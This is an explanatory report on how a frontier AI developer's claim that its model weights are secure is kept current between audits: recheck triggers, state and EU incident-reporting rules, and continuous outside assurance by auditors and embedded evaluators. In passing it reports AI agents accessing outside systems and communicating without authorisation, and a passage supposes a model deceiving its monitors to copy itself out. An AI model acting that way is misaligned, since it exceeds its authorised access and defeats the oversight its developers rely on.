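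When the head of security leaves, staff close her accounts within an hour and replace any shared passwords and keys she knew within a day. Her colleagues then have five days to find a new owner for every measurement, exception and approval in her name. Someone else should also review the search for theft, because she judged it complete on 8 March. Her judgement may have been sound, but the claim's status depends on it and she is no longer there to explain it. If she had left halfway through the search, the claim should have stayed suspended.

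Each event alone needs only a partial recheck, but together they affect all six assumptions in the developer's table of measurements. The new site affects the inventory, access, theft time and attestation, and the flaw affects repairs and attestation. The departure affects access and the monthly review of criminals' abilities, which she used to approve. The developer should therefore schedule a full recheck by the end of April instead of waiting for the following January.

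### Too many triggers or too few?

Broad triggers can overload assessors. If a full recheck takes 40 days of an assessor's time, three in one quarter would take 120 days, or nearly all of two people's working time. FedRAMP calls its old permission process one of the largest incentives for cloud companies to create separate government versions of their services, which suggests that such burdens also change what companies do. A frontier developer facing a similar burden might put off useful repairs or stop reporting changes that it could plausibly call routine.

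Narrow triggers are easy to avoid. Suppose the developer must recheck only when engineers raise the outbound limit by more than 15 percent at once. They could raise it by 10 percent every month and never trigger a recheck, yet after a year the limit would be more than three times as high. The time needed to steal M would have fallen from 23 days to about seven. The engineers might not intend to avoid a check, since each increase could be a sensible response to having more customers.

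Measuring the combined result of the changes, instead of the size of each one, solves this particular problem. If the threshold for the theft time were 14 days, the sixth increase would trigger a recheck however small it was. EUCC follows the same principle when it treats several minor changes as one major change. For changes that are hard to quantify, the developer can compare the whole system with its state at the last full recheck rather than its state last week.

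A company could also avoid triggering a new check by describing a new building as an extension of an existing site, or by saying the weights are there only for a "temporary" test. It is harder to avoid a trigger based on facts, such as the existence of a copy of M managed by administrators whom no assessor has examined.

The workload is manageable if most triggers first lead to a much smaller check than a full recheck. If there are 200 changes a month, spending a day on each would occupy about ten assessors. If software can clear 180 of them, a staff member spends an hour on each of the other 20, and one of those needs a five-day partial recheck, the total is less than eight days of staff time. The software will sometimes clear a change it shouldn't, so someone should also examine a random sample of the 180.

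Who classifies a change as major or minor also matters. FedRAMP lets the provider decide, which is fast, but requires the provider to keep records that FedRAMP can ask to see. Under EUCC the certification body decides, which makes it harder for a company to call a major change minor, though the body may never learn of a change that the company doesn't report. A developer could combine the two by classifying changes itself and letting an outside assessor overrule it. The assessor should also count how often staff use the emergency exception, because a developer that declares an emergency every week is probably using the exception to avoid the check.

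## What incident reports contribute

A developer can act on its own triggers, but the customers, regulators and other companies that rely on its security claim usually learn of a problem only if the developer reports it. A report may prove the claim false, weaken it, or show that a control worked. A year without reports may mean that there were no incidents, that nobody noticed them, or that no law required the developer to report them.

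### Five kinds of incident

The table applies five categories to the illustrative claim that model M is protected against organised cybercrime.

| Kind of incident | Example | What it implies for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A copy of M turns up on a criminal group's server | The claim is false |
| Suspected theft | Two terabytes left a site overnight and nobody can explain why | The claim has no support until investigators find another explanation |
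| Unauthorised access | An intruder logged in to the storage that holds M, with no sign of copying | The argument about access was wrong, but the claim may still be true |
| Control failure without known access | The meter for outbound traffic was off for nine days | The evidence has a nine-day gap, which other records may fill |
| Near miss | An alarm stopped an intruder just before they reached M's storage | The claim held, perhaps because of a single control |

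Whether a proven theft makes a security claim false depends on the claim's wording. If a state steals model M's weights, a claim that covers only theft by organised cybercriminals is still literally true, but the developer can no longer argue that nobody can run M without its safeguards.

Near misses can be a sign that other intruders succeeded unnoticed, even though the last control worked each time. Suppose that control is an alarm that stops 80 percent of the intruders who reach it. Ten near misses then suggest 12 or 13 attempts, of which two or three succeeded. A developer that counts its near misses should also estimate how many intruders its alarm missed.

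An incident can also change category. If staff compare the nine missing days with the network provider's records and find half a terabyte of unexplained traffic, the control failure becomes a suspected theft. A developer that waits until it is sure of the category may therefore report weeks late.

### Does anyone have to be hurt?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or exfiltration (copying out), but only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a theft that has not yet hurt anyone doesn't meet this definition.

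The same condition appears in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which also requires independent audits. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's reporting rules cover more incidents for companies that sign its voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines these by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and names the exfiltration of model weights as an example. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it doesn't have to report a theft that has not yet caused harm.

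| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Failed control, no known theft | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Deadline | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
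| Recipient | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Regular summary | None required | Anonymised, yearly from 2027 | Anonymised, yearly from 2028 | Anonymised, yearly from 2029 |

The three state laws make one exception to the injury requirement that could matter for weights. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one has been injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A theft in which a model tricked its monitors and copied itself out could therefore be reportable the same day, though a theft by a criminal who tricked the same monitors would not be.

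New York's lawmakers originally chose a much wider definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered the theft or accidental release of weights, unauthorised access to them, and "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". An incident did not have to injure anyone, but it had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The developer might have had to report a nine-day failure of the outbound-traffic meter at a site that held M.

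*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 and its replacement in March 2026. The change may make it easier for developers to comply with the laws of several states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The change also reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

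### What the injury condition does to the deadlines

Suppose a criminal group copies M on 3 March 2027 and the developer finds out on 10 March. If the developer has signed the EU Code, its first report is due by 15 March, but it does not have to report the theft to the three states. In November the group uses M to help make a poison that injures someone, and the developer learns of the connection on 20 November. Its reports are now due in New York and Illinois by 23 November and in California by 5 December, more than eight months after it discovered the theft. If nobody traces the poison to the stolen copy, the states get no report.

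All three states also set a 24-hour reporting deadline for imminent danger to life. It applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it doesn't help in the months before the first injury.

Whether anyone was injured is a poor test of whether a weight theft is serious. Nobody can recall the stolen copy, and if it is misused in November, a government that heard about the theft in March has had eight months to prepare. Under an injury test, it would hear only after the misuse. There is still a reasonable argument for defining reportable incidents narrowly, since an agency that receives hundreds of reports about minor faults may overlook the serious one.

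Two other provisions of California's law partly make up for this. The first bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that discovers the theft of M could keep quiet, but might break the law if it kept telling the public that M was secure. The second protects certain employees who warn the Attorney General or a federal authority of a specific and substantial danger, so a member of the security team may be able to report an incident that the company doesn't have to report.

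Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposes a wider duty. Developers would have to report any unauthorised exfiltration of weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone was hurt. Unlike the state laws, the proposal would not cover unauthorised access without copying, so developers would not have to report an intruder who opened the files but took nothing. They would not have to report a failed control either, although they would separately have to tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses their penetration tests had found.

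### Three delays

A reporting deadline shortens the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it, but not the delay before the incident is discovered or the delay between the report and a revised security claim.

An incident at OpenAI in 2026 illustrates the difference, although it was not a theft of weights. In June, OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Depending on the exact days, OpenAI took one to three months to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it. Even if OpenAI had reported the access within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have heard at least a month after the event.

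Anthropic also took roughly three months to discover the earliest of the three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. That incident happened in April 2026, according to US Representative Greg Casar's (2026) summary of the company's account, which also gives the length of the delay. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and published the results on 30 July, so nearly the whole delay came before discovery. Anthropic explains that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

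It isn't always clear when a company has discovered an incident. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it starts only when managers understand what happened. In New York and Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. That leaves less room for delay, but lawyers could still disagree about whether a junior engineer's knowledge counts as the company's.

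Developers can also take a long time to revise a claim. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were missing from its human feedback platforms until April 2026, but the company didn't correct the affected risk rating until August. None of the three state laws requires a developer to revise a security claim after an incident. Large developers must describe what would make them update their safety frameworks, but they choose the criteria themselves. A developer can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance to suspend its claim on reasonable suspicion, because the claim's status then changes before anyone finishes the report.

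### Why "no incidents reported" is weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public.

Suppose that, before looking at any reports, an outsider thinks there was a 10 percent chance that somebody stole M during the year. Let *q* be the chance that such a theft would have led to a public report. It is the chance that the developer would notice the theft, multiplied by the chance that the public would then hear about it. If the year passes without a report, and nobody reports thefts that didn't happen, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a theft happened anyway as

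0.1 × (1 − *q*) / (1 − 0.1 × *q*)

| Developer notices a theft | Public hears about a theft it noticed | *q* | Chance of a theft after a year without reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 1.1% |

In the first row, a year with no reported theft raises the outsider's confidence that M is safe from 90 to 90.3 percent. Better detection makes little difference if the developer keeps the thefts it finds private, and full disclosure makes only a modest difference if the developer misses most thefts.

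Waiting longer doesn't help much either. With a 10 percent chance of theft every year, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 41 percent. If a theft that goes unreported in the year it happens stays hidden, five years without a report would lower that chance only to 40 percent with the first row's figures, and to about 5 percent with the last row's.

The state summaries will have the same weakness. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Even if it lists no critical safety incidents, several developers could have lost their weights during 2026, provided nobody was hurt. Data on any incidents it does list will be anonymous and combined, so a customer won't be able to tell which developer's claim to doubt.

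A developer can make its silence more informative by publicly promising to announce every confirmed theft and by publishing the results of its detection drills, such as staff noticing nine of ten simulated thefts. Drills cover only methods that the testers thought of, so the detection rate would probably be lower than 90 percent against a real attacker, but without any such figure an outsider can only guess at *q*.

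Reporting no minor incidents can be a bad sign. Suppose two developers of similar size face similar attackers, and one reports a dozen near misses a year while the other reports none. The second may have better outer defences, but it may also not be looking for near misses, or its staff may be afraid to report them. An outsider should ask for the second developer's drill results before concluding that it is safer.

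### What Congress asked Anthropic

Answers to some of the questions Casar asked Anthropic in August and September 2026 would help an outsider estimate *q*. The questions were about the break-ins by Anthropic's models, not stolen weights.

Some of the questions were about detection. Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, another company involved in the tests, had seen unusual activity before 23 July, such as unexpected outbound network traffic. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The last question is important for a weight-security claim because logs can't help anyone stop a theft if nobody reads them until an investigation afterwards.

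Casar also asked how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, and whether the company had told the government, the affected parties or the public. He requested the internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident to senior management and report it to outsiders.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar called the response "insufficient" because it left most of his questions without a full answer and didn't include the logs he had asked for. He set a new deadline of 15 September. Anthropic had already said it was planning an independent review with METR, and Casar asked the company to publish METR's findings in full, with a complete timeline.

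The logs are harder to request than the rest because they could contain details that help an attacker. Anthropic might reasonably show them to METR or a government agency without publishing them. The number of incidents and the rules for escalating them would reveal much less, and would let an outsider judge how much to infer from the company's silence about other incidents.

### Publication or confidentiality?

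All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's legislature justified this by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". If M's developer reports that an intruder used a flaw that is still unrepaired, publishing the report would reveal the flaw to other attackers. Companies will probably also write more openly about their mistakes if competitors and customers can't read the reports.

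But secrecy also keeps information from people who may depend on the security claim, such as a cloud customer, an insurer, or another company that uses M in its own products. Even officials may not see everything, because California can share incident reports with lawmakers and the governor but may redact what companies describe as trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

The summaries will also be slow. If a developer reports the theft of M's weights to Illinois in January 2027, the incident might not appear until the summary due by January 2029. By then the developer may have replaced M twice, but the thief would still have a working copy.

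Publishing in stages would avoid most of this conflict. The developer could immediately tell the government and any partner with the same weakness, in confidence. At the same time, it could announce that it had suspended its claim, without explaining why. Attackers might infer that something was wrong, but not where. After the repair or after 90 days, whichever came first, the developer could publish the category of incident, the dates of the event, its discovery and its report, and which records it had searched for signs of copying.

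### Sharing with other developers

Developers can learn from each other's incidents. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the problem. If he is right, OpenAI's disclosure ended Anthropic's three-month delay in catching it.

The California, Illinois and New York laws don't mention sending an incident report to another developer or to a cloud provider that holds several companies' weights. California and Illinois let officials pass reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York lets its new office share them with other government bodies. A federal agency that received a report could issue a general warning, but it would first have to recognise that other companies were at risk.

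Anthropic's proposal includes a channel for developers to report distillation attacks to a government agency and each other. They would report stolen weights only to the government. Developers may hesitate to warn each other about weight thefts, because a detailed warning shows competitors which of their defences failed.

The benefit could be large, though. Suppose a criminal group uses the same method against five developers, each with an independent 30 percent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 83 percent. If that developer warns the other four, they can search their logs for that method, even though most of them would have missed it alone.

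The warning has to arrive quickly to prevent thefts as well as reveal them. If transfers are limited to ten megabytes per second, a thief needs about 14 hours to copy a half-terabyte version of M. A warning sent five days after discovery, the EU Code's deadline for a first report, would protect only developers the group had not yet attacked.

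## Who should verify the claim between audits

A developer that relies on its own staff or a competitor's warning to discover a theft may find out too late. An outside assessor with standing access to the relevant people, records and settings could instead check throughout the year how the developer protects its weights. Developers have only just begun to allow this, so the case for it rests mostly on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

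### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for continuous outside assurance has five premises:

1. Facts that the claim depends on change between audits.
2. Some of these changes make the claim false.
3. Nobody can undo a theft of weights.
4. Monitoring finds enough of the changes earlier than the next audit would.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost and any risk that the monitoring adds.

There is good evidence that the facts behind a security claim change between audits, some much faster than others. Within about a month in spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to use computers run by two more companies, and engineers can raise an outbound limit in minutes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. But they also list a company's security posture among the things that change more slowly, which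 an auditor could examine once or twice a year. That schedule suits guards and approval rules better than outbound limits and lists of copies.

It is less clear how often a change makes the claim false. Many changes only remove the evidence for it, as the Fabricked flaw did in the earlier example. There is no public case of a change between audits leading to a theft of frontier weights, so nobody can say with confidence how quickly an audit loses its value.

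The theft of model weights is almost certainly permanent, and an outside assessor who discovers it a week later can't reverse it. It is therefore important to find any open route to the weights before a thief uses it, and an assessor can help with that. Stopping a theft that takes 14 hours is a job for the developer's own security staff.

The premise about monitoring is the weakest. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, compared seven US schemes for enforcing security rules in industries including nuclear power, health care and card payments. In the card-payment scheme, independent tests found that some scanning tools did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off on some platforms for 11 months without setting off an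 alarm. Developers should therefore rely on monitoring only for failures it has been shown to catch.

Even if all five premises are true, the developer's own staff could do the monitoring. The argument for an outsider needs a further premise, that companies check themselves less well than outsiders would. Mitch and colleagues cite two US cases as evidence for this. Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments, and when they began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The defence department let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication.

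This is good evidence for outside checks, but it comes from periodic audits, so it doesn't show that outsiders need to be there all year.

### Four levels of outside assurance

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) come from Brundage and colleagues, who propose four.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Proposed use | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, and limited internal information | Limited: the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements | Minimum for all frontier AI | $300,000 to $600,000 |
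| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, safety cases, past incidents and staff interviews | Moderate: the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | High: only sophisticated deception or an industry-wide flaw is likely to mislead the auditor | Risks of greater concern, or companies with strong reasons to cut corners | Several million dollars a year |
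| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Very high: the findings should hold even if the company tries to cheat | Very high stakes, such as checking an agreement between the US and China | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-year. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if large investments began soon. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they know the practical obstacles but could also gain from more auditing.

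An AAL measures confidence in an audit's findings, whereas RAND's security levels measure protection against attackers. An auditor could therefore report at AAL-3 that a developer's defences stop only amateur attackers.

An AAL-1 audit would add very little support for the claim about model M, because an auditor who tests a model through an interface learns almost nothing about who can copy its files. An AAL-2 audit could reveal basic failures in security controls, but could miss a forgotten backup on a system outside its sample. At AAL-3, auditors would directly verify every material part of the developer's information security, and the certificate would automatically become invalid after a material change. Auditors could still miss an unpublished processor flaw.

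The four levels therefore allow a mix of yearly audits and continuous monitoring. Brundage and colleagues would match each check to how fast its subject changes, with periodic reviews of governance, extra reviews after major events, and automatic monitoring of settings that change constantly.

### Does the benefit exceed the cost?

Suppose an annual audit costs $1 million and continuous outside assurance costs $5 million, roughly in line with the table. Suppose a theft of M would cause $1 billion of harm and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. If continuous assurance prevented a quarter of such thefts, the annual chance would fall by 1.25 percentage points and the expected harm by $12.5 million a year, about three times the extra cost of $4 million.

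If the assessors' access adds one percentage point to the chance of theft, the benefit shrinks to $2.5 million, and the annual audit becomes the better choice. Apart from the prices, these figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a developer should worry more about how it gives assessors access than about their fees.

Much of the $1 billion would also fall on other people. Mitch and colleagues point out that a company may have too little incentive to invest in security when a breach would harm the public more than the company. Continuous assurance could therefore be worthwhile for society but look like a waste of money to the developer. If so, developers will probably buy too little of it unless customers, insurers or governments insist.

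### A deeper audit or a faster one?

Critics can argue that frequent checks miss the main problem, which is safeguards that were never in place. The health-care organisations and defence contractors in RAND's study lacked basic safeguards, and faster monitoring of their existing ones would not have revealed the gaps. For $5 million, a developer could instead commission about five thorough audits by different firms. Press reports placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 in December 2026, so even leading developers may have gaps that predate any recent change.

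A developer needs a deep audit first and monitoring afterwards. The audit identifies what matters, monitoring shows when any of it changes, and the next deep audit looks for what both missed. Critics of monitoring are therefore right that a developer that has never let an outsider examine its weight security in depth should spend its money on a deep audit first.

### Assessors as a new target

An assessor with standing access is one more person whom criminals can bribe, threaten or hack. If each of six assessors had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to steal the weights, and each could reach the weights alone, they would add about 0.6 percentage points to the annual risk. That would cancel almost half the benefit in the example above. Assessors who can't reach the weights may still learn as much about the company's weak points as one of its own security engineers knows.

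The problem grows when one organisation assesses several companies. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an intruder in METR's systems might learn about both developers.

Supporters can reply that someone who checks weight security rarely needs the weights. The assessor needs settings, access records and test results, and can usually read them without being able to change or copy them. Brundage and colleagues suggest company-issued devices, work on the company's premises, and dividing sensitive subjects among different auditors. They also describe software that lets outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it on small systems, using hardware isolation on NVIDIA's H100. Such isolation has been attacked, so the software would need careful review before anyone used it with frontier weights.

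These precautions reduce the risk but also limit what assessors can find. An assessor who can't take notes may struggle to compare this month's list of copies with last month's. The developer could solve that problem by keeping the assessor's notes at its site, in a locked room or on an isolated computer.

### Assessors who become dependent

An assessor who spends years in a developer's office makes friends there and gets used to its habits, so an exception that once seemed alarming can come to seem normal. The assessor's employer may also need the developer's fees. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, the assessor may fear losing future work or access after a harsh report.

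Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor that works inside the company, illustrates the concern about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, and will pay for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

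Annual auditors face much the same pressure, since they also want the client to hire them again. The best response is therefore to reduce dependence on the client through rules that apply to both. Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and no direct shareholdings for lead auditors. For AAL-3, they want someone other than the developer to pay.

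Other industries treat an auditor as too dependent when one client provides more than about 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A specialist firm might be unable to meet that limit, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to serve. A developer could instead rotate the individual auditors every year or two and have a separate firm repeat a sample of their work.

### Automated checks and new threats

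Continuous assurance depends heavily on automatic checks, and people tend to stop looking for problems once every check passes. A security expert whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed warned that organisations under rigid rules may complete a checklist and assume they are secure. Automatic checks can also become outdated, just as official guidance can. The US government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants, and some of the plants found the standards no longer relevant to them.

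Without automation, assessors would spend much of their time on routine comparisons, such as checking whether 1,000 servers have the right firmware. Software can do that and leave them time to look for new threats. To make sure they use that time as intended, the developer could reserve a day a week for questions that no existing check covers, and let the assessors choose them. It could also give each check an expiry date, after which someone has to explain why it is still useful. Both measures cost money without producing visible results in most weeks, so a contract should protect them from budget cuts.

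### Internal auditors, outside firms, embedded evaluators or inspectors?

Four kinds of assessor could check the claim, and each is better at some parts of the job than others.

| Assessor | Main strength | Main weakness | Most useful task for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Wide access all year, with few new outsiders | Works for the company it assesses | Checking outbound limits, access lists and exceptions |
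| Periodic external audit | A fresh and thorough look | The evidence ages between visits | Finding gaps that nobody inside has listed |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside judgement all year | Few people, with a scope the company agrees to | Checking that a trigger really leads to a review |
| Government inspection | Legal power to demand access and repairs | Limited staff, and rules that can become outdated | Testing defences against the strongest attackers |

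An internal audit team reports to the board of directors, which gives it some protection from the managers whose work it examines. Gomez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an internal head of audit hires outside specialists for particular tasks. This exposes fewer secrets than handing the whole job to another company, but raises more doubts about independence. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit by itself independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

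Embedded evaluators work for an outside organization but can see a company's internal systems, though the current teams are small. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October 2026. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that large banks get bigger teams with rotating staff, and that METR's researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

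Government inspectors have powers that the other verifiers lack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend a plant's licence, and it focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to achieve the highest security of the approaches they compare, and they include defending against attacks by states among the regime's goals. Government testers could try such attacks themselves.

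Legal powers achieve little without enough staff to use them. The US health department once had as few as 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so finding inspectors with the right skills may matter more than having many of them. Legal powers can also lapse. The authority for the chemical-plant scheme expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce the scheme.

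Voluntary schemes also have problems. The US electricity industry ran one for years, and some companies didn't fully comply until Congress made penalties possible in 2005. But Mitch and colleagues caution that there is too little public data to say which kind of regime produces the best security, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

For a claim of protection against organised cybercrime only, internal auditors could sensibly run the daily checks, while an embedded outsider has the authority to suspend the claim. A different firm would carry out a deep audit every year, so that no group judges its own work. A claim of protection against leading states would also need government testers, because private firms usually can't imitate such attackers.

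### Does Illinois' audit cover weights?

Illinois is the only one of the three US states with frontier AI laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must hire an auditor every year.

The text the Illinois General Assembly passed covers weight security indirectly. A developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied. If the framework includes two-person approval, the auditor can look for evidence of it. The framework doesn't have to name a class of attackers, so a developer could pass the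 audit with practices that wouldn't stop organised criminals.

The word "unreleased" is also slightly ambiguous. It probably means weights the developer hasn't published, which would include M even while customers pay to use it. A developer could argue that it means only models not yet on sale. The act's wording favours the broader reading, because it uses "deploy" for offering a model to others, and lawmakers who meant unsold models could have written "undeployed".

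The auditor gets all reasonably necessary materials, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. The auditor must also have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models, but the act doesn't mention experts in preventing theft.

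The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact details to protect its cybersecurity, so the part about weights may well be the most heavily redacted.

### Other laws and the voluntary pledges

California's frontier law makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't require an independent auditor to check. California lawmakers have separately proposed a public register of AI auditors, which could help developers find an auditor and help the public report a bad one. The register wouldn't by itself require anyone to examine weight security.

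The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, which would include theft. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. The Act sets no fixed schedule for these evaluations, so a developer could go years without one.

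Federal measures in the United States are voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it specifies neither a common auditor nor a testing method.

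The accord's commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), don't mention theft of weights. They mention cybersecurity only as one of the areas in which companies should monitor what their models can do. A company could meet them by testing whether M can hack other systems, without checking how well M's own weights are protected. The government reportedly chose not to publish its voluntary framework for frontier developers (Center for American Progress, 2026), so the public can't check whether it covers weights.

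The embedded-evaluator pledges are more specific about access. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. METR can publish findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval, though Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its permission to publish. Weight security could fall under "practices", but the published terms don't list it.

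On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they will not initially cover weight theft. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Publication rules could limit what an assessor of weight security can report. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a similar rule applied to weight security and an engineer mentioned a forgotten backup, the assessor could report it only after finding the backup or getting the company to confirm it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would warn readers that a question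 remains open.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Does an outsider check weight security? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois' audits, from 2028 | Yes | Yes, against the developer's own published practices |
| California's frontier law | Yes | No audit required |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Possible, but not on a fixed schedule |
| White House accord | No | Not mentioned |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Not listed, though METR may examine Anthropic's practices |
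| Four evaluators at OpenAI | No | Not among the initial subjects |

Anthropic and OpenAI could close much of this gap by adding weight security to their existing agreements. Most current evaluators specialise in model behaviour, so they would need to bring in people who can test networks, data centres and access controls. Brundage and colleagues note that such specialists are already well established, and recommend that the lead auditor see their findings even if the developer hires the specialists separately. Otherwise, one team could examine the model and another the company's ordinary computer systems, each assuming the other had checked who could copy M.
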